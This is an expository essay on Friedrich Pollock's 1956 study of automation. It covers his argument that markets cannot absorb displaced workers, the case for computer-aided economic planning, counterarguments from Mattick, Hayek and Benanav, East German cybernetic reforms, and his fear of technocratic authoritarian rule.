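# Friedrich Pollock's case for economic planning in response to automation

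## Who was Friedrich Pollock, and what was his 1956 study of automation?

Friedrich Pollock (1894–1970) was a German economist and a co-founder of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. The Institute was the home of the Frankfurt School, a circle of social theorists who started from Marx and included Max Horkheimer, Theodor W. Adorno and Herbert Marcuse. In 1956 Pollock published a book on automation, then a new word for production in which machines take over human tasks, including the control of other machines. He doubted that the market would provide new work for the people these machines displaced. He wanted government intervention and, beyond that, a long-term plan for the whole economy, which computers would help to draw up. He also warned that automation left to the market could produce an authoritarian society under a small technical elite.

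Pollock's better-known colleagues have long overshadowed him, as Jacobin's *Friedrich Pollock Is a Crucial Guide to the Rise of Automation* (2023) notes, and he did little to prevent it. The historian Philipp Lenhard, who edits his collected writings, says Pollock had no wish for attention and saw himself as working in Horkheimer's service. His job in the circle was to say "where the journey is going", a phrase of Horkheimer's that Lenhard repeated in an interview with Pirkl (2018), *Er hat gesagt, wohin die Reise geht*. Pollock worked out where the economy was heading, and the philosophers built on his answer.

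Pollock's father, a Jewish leather manufacturer, intended him to take over the firm. As a teenager in Stuttgart, Pollock met Horkheimer, another manufacturer's son who, like him, did not want to join his father's business. They were in Munich in 1919 when troops and right-wing militias crushed the short-lived soviet republic, and they helped some of the defeated leftists escape. Pollock began to read Marx in those months. He took his doctorate in Frankfurt in 1923 with a thesis on Marx's theory of money. Their friend Felix Weil, a grain merchant's son, worked out the plan for an institute of Marxist research in conversations with Pollock and Horkheimer, and then paid for it. The institute opened in 1924. Pollock handled its administration, led it briefly in 1930 before Horkheimer took over, and moved most of its money abroad before Hitler came to power.

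### What Pollock knew about planning

Lenhard (2018) reports in *Friedrich Pollock und der »westliche Marxismus«* that Pollock, from his thesis onward, considered a socialist society with markets, money and credit a contradiction in terms. Such a society would need another way to perform the functions of markets, and Pollock soon had the chance to see a country try to create one.

In 1927 the Marx-Engels Institute in Moscow, which was collecting copies of Marx's papers with Pollock's help, invited him to the tenth anniversary of the October Revolution. He stayed for several weeks to study the Soviet planned economy, in which a central authority was supposed to decide what the country produced. He wanted to know how the planning was organised and where the bottlenecks were. The resulting book, *Die planwirtschaftlichen Versuche in der Sowjetunion, 1917–1927* (roughly, "Experiments in Economic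 Planning in the Soviet Union"), appeared in 1929, and Lenhard calls it the first systematic study of the early Soviet economy.

Pollock's study of Soviet planning was unflattering, according to a biographical sketch by Rolf Wiggershaus, a historian of the Frankfurt School, reprinted in The Charnel-House's *On the work of Friedrich Pollock*. The study's longest chapter deals with Gosplan, the state planning commission, whose first plans were absurdly inadequate and only gradually became realistic. Pollock recorded glaring mistakes, changes of direction and repeated reorganisations. He was still sympathetic, and wrote of the "heroes and martyrs of the planned economy". He admired the aim of joining many partial plans into one that would eventually cover the entire economic process.

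Pollock's view of what was wrong with capitalism helps explain the appeal of that aim. He thought its weakness was disproportion, meaning that some branches of the economy outgrow others because nobody coordinates them. Planning seems a direct remedy for that problem. Many other Marxists of the time, including his colleague Henryk Grossmann, expected falling profits to bring the system down.

Pollock believed the Soviet case had disproved the claim that a socialist planned economy was impossible. But he wrote that the Soviet planners could risk reckless experiments because food production carried on largely unaffected and the population put up with very few industrial goods. Neither condition held in a densely populated industrial country. So his evidence for planning came from an economy quite unlike the America he would write about in 1956.

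Wiggershaus raises a more basic objection. Pollock had defined a socialist planned economy by its politics as well as its economics, requiring both a classless society and social ownership of the means of production (factories, land, machines). He then left politics out of the book, so it offered evidence only that a state could direct an economy, which a fascist state might do just as well. The objection seems right, and some details in the book strengthen it. Pollock quoted Trotsky's demand that the state redeploy workers like soldiers wherever the plan needed them. Nor was he yet troubled by rule by experts. He noted that thirteen of the twenty-four leading members of Gosplan's central office were engineers, and commented only that they would need the backing of specialists and theorists.

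Pollock took the subject further in two essays of 1932. In one, on agriculture, he argued that planned industrial farming could largely secure the food supply, provided the state took over the small farms and centralised them. He regarded independent peasants as politically unreliable and thought society should expropriate them. Lenhard says that Pollock was already severely critical of the Bolshevik regime, but that this argument now reads like a defence of Stalin's campaign against the kulaks, the better-off peasants, which killed hundreds of thousands of people.

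The other essay appeared in the first volume of the Institute's new journal, the *Zeitschrift für Sozialforschung* (1932), and dealt with the prospects for a planned economy during the Depression. In it, Pollock distinguished planning that leaves the means of production in private hands from planning based on social ownership, and he considered only the second to be socialism. The Soviet study had conflated the two. The distinction partly answers Wiggershaus's complaint, since in drawing it Pollock conceded that planning alone does not determine who holds power.

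In exile, Pollock observed other states that steered their economies. He reached New York in 1934, and in 1941 he published an essay on state capitalism, his name for an economy in which the state replaces the market as the main coordinator. During the war he advised two American agencies, the Board of Economic Warfare and the War Production Board. When he returned to Frankfurt in 1950, he had spent more than twenty years studying what could replace the market.

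### The book and its sources

Pollock's years in the United States also explain why he wrote about automation so early. The word became common there after 1947, when Del Harder, a vice president of Ford, set up an automation department at the company, and by 1955 a congressional subcommittee had published a report on the subject. The Frankfurt scholars brought this debate home with them, as Frey (2024) points out in *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia*, and it made Pollock one of the first people in West Germany to research automation.

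Pollock published a study of automation in *Sociologica*, a volume of essays from the Institute, in 1955, and expanded it into the book *Automation* in 1956. Its German subtitle accurately describes it as "materials" for judging the economic and social consequences of automation. Pollock gathered what engineers, managers, trade unions and officials had written, set out their opinions at length, and added his own. The bibliography of the English edition has 282 items. The Charnel-House calls the book a workmanlike survey, and observes that Pollock never names Marx although he uses Marx's concepts throughout. Readers need to take some care with the book, because Pollock may doubt a proposal that he reports.

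The book has two parts. The first covers automation up to the end of 1954, explaining the technology and giving a short history from wartime devices for aiming anti-aircraft guns to the electronic computer. The second covers the new methods and machines of 1955 alone. The first part probably grew out of the original study, and Pollock probably wrote the second to catch up with a fast-moving field. Nearly all the evidence is American, with a few mentions of other Western countries and the Soviet Union. Even in the United States, the facts were hard to get because employers worried about how their workers would react and hid how much labour each new machine saved. This is a weakness in a book about jobs, though Pollock could do little about it.

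In the last chapter, Pollock asks whether automation is a blessing or a curse. Many people were asking this in 1955. The American Secretary of Labor had spoken of a fear of change, machines, unemployment and even science itself, and had added that none of this was new. Pollock was more worried because he expected a lasting rise in unemployment, but he avoided firm predictions and tried to give readers enough material to reach their own view.

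By 1958 the book had appeared in four other languages. An Italian translation, *Automazione* (1956), came out in the same year as the original, and a Japanese one followed in 1958. W. O. Henderson and W. H. Chaloner translated the book into English, and Praeger published it in New York as *Automation: A Study of Its Economic and Social Consequences* (1957). Its British title was *The Economic and Social Consequences of Automation*. The French edition, *L'Automation* (1957), was an adaptation, with an extra study by Pierre Rolle and a preface by the sociologist Georges Friedmann. In Germany, Edgar Salin (1958) reviewed the book for a leading economics journal, and newspapers and radio also covered it. A revised German edition followed in 1964, with Rolle and Emil J. Walter as contributors.

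### What Pollock meant by automation

There was no agreed definition of automation in 1956, and Pollock sorted the ones he found into three kinds. Some writers thought the word only caused confusion, because automation just continued what people had been doing since the Stone Age, handing work to tools and machines. Others kept the term for a new method of production, defined by one machine controlling another. A third group defined automation by what the worker loses. In their view, it begins when machines take over the mental work of directing and checking, which had kept people on the factory floor after engines replaced their muscles.

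Pollock's own definition, which he called provisional and qualified with reservations, draws on the last two. He defined automation as a technique of industrial production, combined with methods of processing data, that industry had introduced since the Second World War. It aims to have machines perform every function that people used to perform, within certain economic limits, and it uses machines to control other machines. Because this is only an aim, a factory with people still working in it can count as automated. The economic limits mean that a firm will automate a task only where it pays to do so, whatever the equipment can do.

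An engine factory shows how automation differs from mechanisation. In a mechanised plant, a power drill bores the cylinders of an engine block, but a worker still clamps the block in place, starts the machine, measures the hole, adjusts the drill as it wears and pushes the block to the next station. A transfer machine can take over some of this work by carrying the block between stations and starting each tool in turn. Ford wanted this kind of equipment in the late 1940s, and engineers called it "Detroit automation". A gauge can then measure each hole and send the result to a control unit, which compares it with the correct diameter and adjusts the drill before the next block arrives. Engineers call this feedback, and it means the worker no longer has to measure the hole or adjust the drill.

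Pasquinelli (2025), a philosopher of technology, writes in *Vectors for Workers* that Pollock distinguished automation from mechanisation by this flow of measurements, that is, by the growing role of information in controlling production. Pasquinelli himself treats the two words as near synonyms.

Pollock had another reason for wanting a new word. In a 1956 lecture in Munich, which Frey summarises, he said that automation's effect on society, above all the prospect of mass unemployment, justified the term, rather than any particular technical marvel. His case for the word therefore rested partly on a forecast. If the unemployment failed to arrive, the people who saw only more mechanisation would have a better case than he allowed. The idea of machines performing every function has also needed qualification. Frey recounts that later German researchers found that people still had to regulate,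 repair and improve automatic plants. These researchers came to speak of automating particular tasks, where others had imagined deserted factories.

### Market, intervention and plan

Pollock's argument turns on three ways of dealing with what happens after the engine factory installs its new line.

The market mechanism coordinates production, investment and jobs through prices and private profit, with no central decision. The car company buys the equipment if it would save enough in wages to justify the price. The workers it lays off look for other employers, who will hire them if doing so is profitable. Nobody is responsible for checking that the number of jobs lost in one place matches the number that open up elsewhere. Many economists think that prices and wages will bring the two numbers roughly into line.

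Corrective intervention means government measures that deal with the results and leave the market in place. The state might retrain the drill operators, hire them to build roads, or pay them an income while they look for work. The company still decides whether and when to install the line.

An overall plan goes much further, covering production and distribution across the whole economy over the long term. Planners decide whether to automate engine plants and what the plants' former workers do next as part of the same calculation. Large companies also plan, sometimes many years ahead, but each plans for itself, and their plans can conflict. An overall plan also differs from public ownership because, as Pollock pointed out in 1932, a state could in principle plan an economy whose factories stayed in private hands.

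## Why did Pollock think the market could not handle automation's effects?

Pollock thought competition between firms and the Cold War arms race made automation irresistible. The French essayist Clément Homs quotes the relevant passages from the French edition of Pollock's book in *La pesadilla del marxismo tradicional* (2016). A company that automates can make more for the same money, or the same amount for less. It saves on wages, stocks, raw materials, waste and floor space. Its competitors then have to match its prices, and they can't do that for long without automating too.

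The arms race, along with competition, drove automation. In a 1955 article included in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation* (1960), the government researcher Edgar Weinberg listed wartime research and continuing defence orders among the reasons for the rush of new equipment. Factories were already using automatic lines to machine artillery shells as well as engine blocks.

Market forces give no one a reason to look after the people who lose their jobs. When a company calculates whether a machine will be profitable, it leaves out the wages its former workers and the trade local shops will lose, and most of what the town will spend on relief, because other people pay those costs. Pollock warned against introducing automation wherever it promised a private profit, while ignoring the social consequences and trusting too much in the market's ability to regulate itself.

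The carmaker Studebaker shows how large the omitted costs can be, although it closed a plant rather than automating it. In December 1963 it gave a week's notice before shutting its works in South Bend, Indiana, which left 7,000 people, over 7% of the city's workforce, without jobs. The economist Ben Seligman, who described the case in Commentary in the mid-1960s, pointed out that announcing layoffs months ahead might hurt a company's share price. A firm can therefore have good reasons to withhold the news its town most needs.

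Other employers might still hire these workers, but Pollock saw no guarantee that enough would. He rejected the popular idea that automation would naturally proceed at a safe pace. He also thought small and medium-sized firms, which had softened earlier slumps, could not survive competition from automated firms, even with government help.

If the displaced workers stay unemployed, they buy less. Other factories then lose customers and lay off workers, and sound machinery stands idle. Pollock wrote that leaving automation to the market would mean accepting a destruction of productive forces (the plant, machines and skills an economy uses) that would make the crisis of the 1930s look small. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already predicted a slump that would make the depression of the thirties "seem a pleasant joke", a remark the Marxist writer Paul Mattick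 quotes in *The Economics of Cybernation* (1962). This is the boldest part of Pollock's argument and the most dependent on the rest, since the slump never starts if the first displaced workers soon find other jobs.

According to Pollock, most workers displaced by automation in 1956 were moving to other jobs, in the same company or elsewhere, and the growing electronics industry was hiring many people. He did not expect this to last. Weinberg's article gives his doubt some support. Assembly employed about 30% of the electronics workforce in early 1953, and engineers were already replacing hand-wired circuits with printed ones and building machines to attach the parts. But Pollock's opponents would also have predicted that a new industry would hire people while old ones shed them.

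### The compensation argument

Those opponents accepted that machines eliminate jobs but denied that this would cause lasting technological unemployment, which arises when labour-saving methods remove jobs faster than new ones appear. Their reasoning, usually called the compensation argument, is that the money a company saves is still spent, and that this spending pays for jobs, though perhaps in another town or trade. If the company cuts its prices, customers buy more of its product or spend what they save on something else. If it keeps the savings as profit, it can invest them, which creates work for the people who build what it invests in. If the union wins a share as higher wages, the workers spend it.

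There is good evidence for the argument. Aaron Benanav, a critic of recent automation theories, notes in New Left Review (2019) that until the 1960s manufacturing employment grew fastest in the industries where technology was changing fastest, because their prices fell the most and demand rose to match. Mattick mentions a favourite example of the time, the French carmaker Renault, which automated heavily after the war and tripled its workforce. Pollock accepted that the new methods would generally lower prices, create new products and enlarge markets, but he disagreed that this would be enough.

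A hypothetical plant has 1,000 workers on a 40-hour week, for a total of 40,000 hours of labour a week. New equipment raises output per hour by 25%, so the plant can make its old output in 32,000 hours, which is full-time work for 800 people. If sales stay flat, the plant has to cut 200 jobs or shorten the week. To keep all 1,000 workers on 40 hours, it has to sell 25% more.

Lower prices may or may not bring in those sales. Suppose wages were half of the plant's costs, the plant passes its whole saving on to customers, and the new equipment costs nothing extra. Labour per unit falls by a fifth, so the price falls by 10%, and that cut would have to raise sales by 25%. This is plausible for something many people want and can't yet afford. It is much less likely for something most households already own, although customers would then have more left to spend on other things.

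The automated plant may also take the extra sales from rivals that still use the old methods. It then dismisses nobody, but those rivals lose work for 250 people, and the unemployment occurs there instead. The Renault example therefore proves little, because it leaves out what happened to workers at Renault's competitors. Mattick thought Renault's experience reflected Western Europe's rapid growth, and that the same machines would have other effects in a stagnant economy.

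Sales in the American car industry were nearly flat for a time. According to union economists, the industry made as many cars in 1963 as in 1955 with 17% fewer workers. An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books uses this figure to argue against the alarmists that productivity had risen no faster than one would expect, and that jobs were lost because the industry had stopped growing. Once people started buying more cars, carmakers hired again.

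### What happened in the United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that technological advance eliminated over a million American manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. This figure, which Seligman used, is the most favourable to Pollock. But it covers only one sector and does not show how many of the workers found other jobs. Moreover, Weinberg, who was at the Bureau, considered the new technology a continuation, in principle, of earlier trends.

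The 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books set out the case that automation was not to blame for unemployment. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3% a year since the war, up from 2% between 1909 and 1947. But the biggest gains were in agriculture, where surplus workers had left for the factories. In manufacturing, output per hour grew by only 2.5% a year. The Department of Labor had also looked at the country's 36 largest industries and thought only 14 could use computers to control production in the coming decade. Eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised. Pollock expected the technology to spread faster than this.

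A survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees makes the effects look smaller still. Over three years, computers displaced 1,628 people. The agencies reassigned 77% of them at the same level, and no more than 2%, or about 33 people, lost their jobs. However, the government was expanding, so it had other jobs to give them. The survey also left out people the agencies would have hired had they not bought computers. The essay concedes this point for growing industries in general, where any harm from automation falls on young people looking for a first job, who don't appear in a count of dismissals.

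In August 1964 Congress created a commission on automation whose members included economists, employers and union leaders. Unemployment was around 5%, although the economy was booming. The commission concluded that if the government used spending and taxes to keep total demand high enough, the only technological unemployment left would be among workers who could not or would not move to growing industries. Three of the union members regretted that the commission had not explicitly called for economic planning.

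A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argued in December 1966 that the commission had avoided the hard question. The economist David Ricardo had once believed that machinery benefits everyone, including workers, but in 1821 he decided that it could do workers lasting harm. The reviewer thought Ricardo was right in principle and gave the example of horses. Their number in the United States had grown steadily for decades, to more than twenty million in 1910. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over their work, and no increase in total spending would have brought it back.

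Unlike horses, people can learn other trades and vote, and the reviewer granted that society would never let the same thing happen to them. But the horse example exposes a gap in the compensation argument, which assumes that the new spending will always create work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. That has usually been true, but no economic law ensures it.

Employment outside farming grew by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963, and people who thought automation was harmless often cited this number. Seligman's best evidence was a breakdown of who created the new jobs, which he found in the government's 1964 manpower report. The job numbers in the last column follow from his percentages.

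| Source of the new jobs, 1957–63 | Share of growth | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local government | 46% | 2.0 million |
| Government procurement | 19% | 0.8 million |
| Nonprofit institutions | 16% | 0.7 million |
| Part-time jobs from private demand | 14% | 0.6 million |
| Full-time jobs from private industry's own efforts | 5% | 0.2 million |

Public money therefore paid directly for about 65% of the growth. Private industry on its own added roughly 36,000 full-time jobs a year, in a private labour force of some 60 million.

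These figures do not refute Pollock, because he predicted mass unemployment if a country left automation to the market, which the United States did not do. He even wrote that government intervention could help the market re-employ surplus workers in the long run, and he thought such intervention practically unavoidable in every industrial country.

They are weak evidence in his favour, though. As Seligman acknowledged, governments were hiring mainly because they had taken on more tasks, and a laid-off factory worker rarely had the skills for the new posts. The whole economy also did poorly in this period. The 1965 essay puts growth at 3.1% a year between 1957 and 1962, down from 3.8% in the previous decade, and blames the Eisenhower administration's tight economic policies. Under better policies, private employers using the same machines might have hired far more people. Crediting government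 spending with the jobs also risks making Pollock's forecast impossible to disprove, because governments always spend something.

The record counts more against Pollock's case for an overall plan. Unemployment fell below 5% in 1965 for the first time since 1957, after a large tax cut and without a plan for the whole economy. In that decade at least, corrective intervention seems to have been enough to prevent anything like the 1930s.

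### Was automation the cause?

Some critics shared Pollock's distrust of the market but doubted that automation was the main problem. Mattick observed that sixteen million Americans had been out of work in the Great Depression, long before anyone worried about automatic factories. Machines had always displaced workers, but employment had grown as long as businesses invested more than they needed to replace worn-out equipment, because the additional investment created more factories and jobs. Mattick called this net investment capital formation, and he thought there had been too little of it in the United States since 1955. American industry was running almost 20% below capacity, and companies were automating to restore their profits without expanding. A worker could thus lose one job because of automation and fail to find another because of weak investment.

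If Mattick was right, the public jobs in Seligman's breakdown were less of a solution than they looked. The government had to pay for them with taxes and borrowing, which Mattick thought came out of private profits and so discouraged investment further. The boom of the mid-1960s counts against this argument, at least in the short run. Still, Mattick did not expect the catastrophe Pollock warned of. He argued that low profits would limit how much companies could automate, and that an economy with twenty million unemployed would provoke political movements strong enough to change it.

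Homs, also a critic of capitalism, objects that Pollock blamed the market while treating automation as a neutral tool. Pollock described employers' motives for cutting labour, but he did not ask whether an economy built on wage labour and profit would still create pressure to cut it under a plan. This objection makes planning seem a less certain remedy, though it does not challenge Pollock's forecast of unemployment.

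Benanav, writing more than fifty years after Mattick, also blames slow growth. He relies on the identity that an industry's employment growth equals its output growth minus its growth in productivity, or output per worker. In French manufacturing between 1950 and 1973, output grew by 5.9% a year and productivity by 5.2%, so employment rose by 0.7%. In the early twenty-first century, employment shrank by about 1.7% a year even though productivity growth had slowed to 2.7%, because output growth had fallen further, to 0.9%.

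The identity is true by definition, so it can't show which side of the subtraction is responsible. Benanav's comparison between countries is better evidence. German and Japanese companies use about 60% more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than American ones, yet in 2017 manufacturing employed 17% of workers in Germany and 15% in Japan, compared with 8% in the United States. Benanav attributes the slowdown to overcapacity. After the war, one country after another built up similar export industries, until world markets were too crowded for any of them to grow quickly. Prices and profits fell, then investment fell too, and no other sector replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth. He thinks this has led to widespread underemployment, meaning too little work or bad work, more than to mass unemployment.

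Benanav's figures end in 2017, so they don't cover the effects of more capable machines since then. For the decades they cover, they suggest that Pollock was wrong about the cause. They fit better with his view from the 1920s that capitalism's weakness was disproportion, because overcapacity on a world scale is a problem of that kind. The planners of any one country would also find it hard to solve, since they could not decide how many car plants their competitors abroad would build.

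## What did Pollock want governments to plan and pay for?

Pollock thought corrective intervention could raise the general standard of living and help the market re-employ surplus workers. But he believed that only an overall plan for many years ahead could reconcile automation with a free society. Most of the specific interventions in his book were demands of the American trade unions, which wanted workers to share the gains from automation with their employers.

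### The unions' programme

The unions wanted the state and the employer to take joint responsibility for every worker who lost a job to automation. Older workers would retire gradually, and the government would hire displaced workers for public works. The unions also wanted shorter hours with no cut in pay.

Pollock reported these demands without adopting them as his own programme. He endorsed intervention in general, but thought it was too early to tell which measure would do most to soften automation's effects in a capitalist economy. That would depend on how far governments and employers took each measure, how they combined them, and the economic and political state of the United States and the world. His caution seems sensible, since the measures help different people. Early pensions, for example, reduce the number of people looking for work, but a forty-year-old drill operator may still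 need a new trade.

The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of American unions, held a conference on automation in April 1955. *The CIO Faces Automation*, a September 1955 article by Gabriel Kolko, describes its main proposal, a guaranteed annual wage. In early 1954 a fifth of the people on state unemployment benefit had used up their entitlement after 26 weeks. Under the United Auto Workers' version, employers would top up the benefit to a full 40-hour wage for a year, for anyone with at least two years' service. A company would pay up to 8% of its current payroll towards this and build up a reserve of 20% of its payroll over five years.

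For a plant with 1,000 workers, a full reserve would equal a year's pay for 200 of them. That is enough for one large round of layoffs, but Kolko doubted that the scheme could survive a depression. It also did nothing for people looking for a first job, and it gave companies a reason to buy machines instead of hiring workers who might later claim from it. One CIO employee privately admitted that it might be a glorified form of severance pay.

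Kolko was more interested in the demands that unions could not win from employers. These included public works, better social security, higher minimum wages, more progressive taxes and more government planning. He thought they were probably the most relevant part of the programme, but the CIO gave them the least attention and did not explain how it would get them adopted.

### Shorter hours at the same pay

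A shorter week looks like the simplest way to save jobs. If sales stay flat, the plant in the earlier example can put all 1,000 workers on a 32-hour week instead of dismissing 200 of them. Suppose each worker earns $80 a week and the plant makes 40,000 parts.

| Arrangement | Jobs | Weekly pay per worker | Weekly wage bill | Wages per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, 40 hours | 1,000 | $80 | $80,000 | $2.00 |
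| After automation, 40 hours | 800 | $80 | $64,000 | $1.60 |
| After automation, 32 hours, same pay | 1,000 | $80 | $80,000 | $2.00 |
| After automation, 32 hours, 10% less pay | 1,000 | $72 | $72,000 | $1.80 |

If weekly pay stays the same, hourly pay rises by 25%, as much as output per hour. Wages per part stay at $2, so there is no wage saving to pay for the machines. The company might still save on materials or floor space, but it gives up the $16,000 a week it would have saved by dismissing 200 people.

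Growing sales would make the choice easier. If the plant sold 12.5% more parts, it would need 36,000 hours of labour. All 1,000 workers could then have a 36-hour week on full pay, and wages per part would still fall to about $1.78.

In *Technology and the Mixed Economy*, Mattick (1969) argued that a general cut in working hours with the same wage bill would make automation pointless for employers, who automate to reduce wage costs. He accepted that a society with enough factories and machines could turn higher productivity directly into higher wages or free time, but thought it would have to give up capitalism first.

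Mattick's point goes too far. By Kolko's figures, the American working week fell by about 25 hours under capitalism between 1870 and 1950. Because the change took eighty years, employers could pay for it out of rising output. Mattick's point is stronger against a sudden cut in hours that uses up the entire gain from a new machine.

Shorter hours may also create fewer jobs than a simple calculation would give, because some workers take second jobs. In Akron, Ohio, the rubber factories had worked six-hour shifts for nearly twenty years. Kolko reports that a third of the rubber workers had two jobs, and that many of the second jobs were also in the rubber plants.

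### How much can a government pay for?

The social scientist Donald Michael, whose 1962 report on automation Mattick discusses, favoured a large programme of public works, which don't depend on an employer's willingness to share its savings. Michael expected each task to need fewer workers, but thought there could be enough useful tasks to employ everyone. He also thought such a programme would conflict with the spirit of capitalism.

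Mattick argued in 1969 that such programmes have a limit because the taxes and borrowing that fund them discourage private investment. As companies invest less, the government has to spend more. Eventually, additional public spending would discourage as much private production as it created. The government would then have to stop, or take ownership of industry and decide on investment itself.

Mattick could not say where this limit was. His main evidence was the Second World War, when the American government bought about half of everything the country produced and investment fell to 2.9% of national product, lower than in any year of the Depression except 1932. However, the wartime government deliberately kept steel and other materials from civilian industry, so the figure is weak evidence of how taxes and borrowing affect investment in peacetime. In 1965, when government accounted for about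 a quarter of national product, Mattick saw considerable room for more spending. Public works can also encourage investment when factories are idle, by bringing them customers.

If Mattick was right, Pollock had good reason to look beyond corrective intervention. A government can pay a displaced worker, but it can't guarantee that private companies will build the factory where he might work next. Similarly, Mattick argued that a government could slow automation only with central control over the whole economy, which would then no longer be a system of free enterprise.

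West German Social Democrats were also looking for a political answer to automation when Pollock's book came out. Schwarz (2015), in *‚Werkzeuge der Geschichte‘*, describes their party congress in Munich in July 1956, where Carlo Schmid spoke about the human and social problems of a "second industrial revolution". The Social Democrats wanted state direction and control to prevent the kind of misery the first had caused. Leo Brandt, an engineer and state official who also spoke at the congress, argued in a book soon afterwards that automation had to benefit the majority of the population, not just bring businessmen quick profits.

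The Social Democrats' opponents disliked the word "revolution". Hanns Seidel, a conservative Bavarian minister, accused the party of turning a technical matter into a political one, and feared that automation would give socialism a new creed now that its old foundations were failing. The East German philosopher Michael Miller attacked the party from the left for trying to combine capitalism with planning. In their 1959 Godesberg programme, the Social Democrats called for as much competition as possible and as much planning as necessary. This was much closer to corrective intervention than to Pollock's overall plan.

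### What computers were supposed to change

Pollock wrote that the biggest obstacle to directing an economy rationally, at least for non-military purposes, had been that officials could not get all the information they needed. Taking consumers' wishes into account would have made their task almost impossible. Pollock had documented the failures of early Soviet planning, but in passages that Homs quotes, he claimed that electronic computers had removed this obstacle and that governments could install these "giant brains", as people then called them, to plan both production and distribution.

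Pollock made an exception for military purposes. In *Planning in an Economy of Abundance*, the American journalist Lippmann (1937) had explained that planning works in wartime because planners supply an army of known size with known requirements, and can ration civilians' goods instead of catering to their varying tastes. Pollock hoped that computers would make peacetime planning possible without rationing.

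Part of the planners' task is arithmetic. Suppose a country wants 100 engines for its cars. Each engine takes two tons of steel, and making a ton of steel wears out a tenth of an engine in the steelworks' pumps and trucks. If *E* is the number of engines the country has to make and *S* the tons of steel, then:

*S* = 2*E*

*E* = 100 + 0.1*S*

The solution is 125 engines and 250 tons of steel, because steelmaking uses 25 of the engines. A national plan has an equation like this for every product. With the standard method, the number of steps to solve them grows roughly with the cube of the number of products.

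A large computer of 1956 could do about ten thousand steps a second. It could have balanced a rough plan for 500 branches of industry in a few hours, but a plan for a million separate products would have taken about three million years. So Pollock was premature if he had a detailed plan in mind. Today's largest supercomputers could do all the steps for the larger plan in about a second, and planners could skip most of those steps because most products directly use only a small number of others.

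### Prices and dispersed knowledge

The best-known arguments against central planning came from two Austrian economists, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Mises argued in 1920 that planners who owned all the factories and materials would have no way to compare costs. They might know exactly how much iron or aluminium an engine block would take, but to choose well between the metals, they would also need to know how valuable each was in its other uses. In a market they could look at the prices, which come from owners and buyers bidding against each other, but there is no bidding when one owner holds all the materials.

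Hayek's argument, set out most fully in 1945, was about knowledge that no central office has. A foreman knows that one of his machines is unreliable, and a shipper knows which boat will leave half empty. Much of this knowledge is local and soon out of date, and people may discover it only when they have a reason to look. Prices let people act on it without reporting it to anyone. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

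Planners had good replies to Mises. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for finding the best use of limited resources, which also produces a value for each scarce material. Planners can use these values to compare iron with aluminium even if nobody trades either metal. The Polish economist Oskar Lange had proposed in the 1930s that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when they piled up. Under his proposal, people would still choose their own jobs and purchases.

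Lange returned to the question in the 1960s and argued that a computer could do this trial and error almost instantly. He also argued that today's prices are a poor guide to investments that will take twenty years to pay off, because they reflect today's shortages, and this argument suits Pollock's long-term plan.

Hayek's objection is harder to answer with a faster computer. The equations for engines and steel require accurate figures for how much steel an engine takes, and a factory manager who wants an easy target has a reason to exaggerate the amount. No figures exist for a production method that nobody has tried.

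Consumers' wishes raise a similar problem. People can tell a planner that they want cars, better housing and longer holidays, but the planner needs to know how much of one they would give up for another. The easiest way to find out is to price goods and see what people buy. Planners could use prices in the shops while still directing investment centrally, as Lange suggested. That would be very different from the socialism without markets or money that Pollock had in mind in the 1920s.

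Some recent supporters of planning want it for a different purpose. Nick Dyer-Witheford, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Cybernetic Planning*, argues that a highly automated society might need planning to keep its abundance within ecological limits. The planners' job would then resemble Lippmann's wartime case more closely, because a cap on emissions is a known target that everything else has to fit. But a government can also enforce a cap by taxing emissions, without planning the whole economy.

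### Cybernetics in the two Germanys

East Germany tried something close to Pollock's idea in the 1960s. It already had central planning, and its leaders knew how badly the system handled information and incentives. They turned to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, which East German engineers had seen described as an American pseudoscience in 1953. In the early 1960s Erich Apel, head of the State Planning Commission, developed a reform called the New Economic System. Schwarz says cybernetics was meant to provide the reform's tools and to disguise the return of market ideas such as profit and price.

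The reformers disagreed about how to use it. The economist Johannes Rudolph wanted to keep central planning and improve it with better statistics, better models and, above all, computers. His view was the closest to Pollock's. The philosopher Georg Klaus thought the planning method was wrong and wanted the economy to regulate itself through feedback, with far fewer central decisions. Klaus seemed to be winning in 1964, when the country's leader, Walter Ulbricht, spoke of the economy's "self-regulation".

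But self-regulation was incompatible with the ruling party's claim to direct everything, and the new Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev was suspicious of the reforms. A revised system in 1967 left less room for self-regulation. The reforms ended after Erich Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971, and in 1972 the party's chief ideologist warned of subversion by cybernetic ideas.

East German planners had more success applying mathematics to narrower problems. Vahrenkamp (2019) describes a boom in optimising freight transport in these years. Freight planners know what they have to move and where it has to go, so they can concentrate on finding the cheapest routes. Pollock's confidence in computers was justified for this kind of problem.

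West Germans also discussed cybernetics, and in 1968 they founded a society in Frankfurt for its use in economic and social affairs. But they did not try to plan the whole economy with it, and they were soon debating whether rule by experts threatened democracy.

East Germany's experience is weaker evidence against Pollock than it might seem. The country was short of advanced technology, partly because of a Western embargo, which Donig (2009) describes as an attempt to keep certain knowledge from socialist states. The party also stopped the reforms before anyone could see how well a computerised plan would work. Still, within ten years of Pollock's book, some of the people who knew central planning best had concluded that better computers would not be enough and that factories needed to make more of their own decisions.

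## Could planning prevent the authoritarian society that Pollock feared?

Pollock compared the society that might result from unplanned automation to an army. An economic general staff, a small group of experts who understood the whole system, would give the orders. Managers and engineers would serve as its officers. The majority would have little say, and the leadership would keep them content with consumer goods and propaganda.

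The hierarchy would come from how automatic factories divide skills. An engine plant needs a few people who can design, program and repair its equipment, and it can't easily replace them. It needs the former drill operator much less, if at all. He gains little by striking if the line runs without him, and he may not understand the technical decisions that affect him. If he is also unemployed, his income depends on the people who run the economy. Pollock feared that this split between a skilled minority and a dependent majority would end in authoritarian rule.

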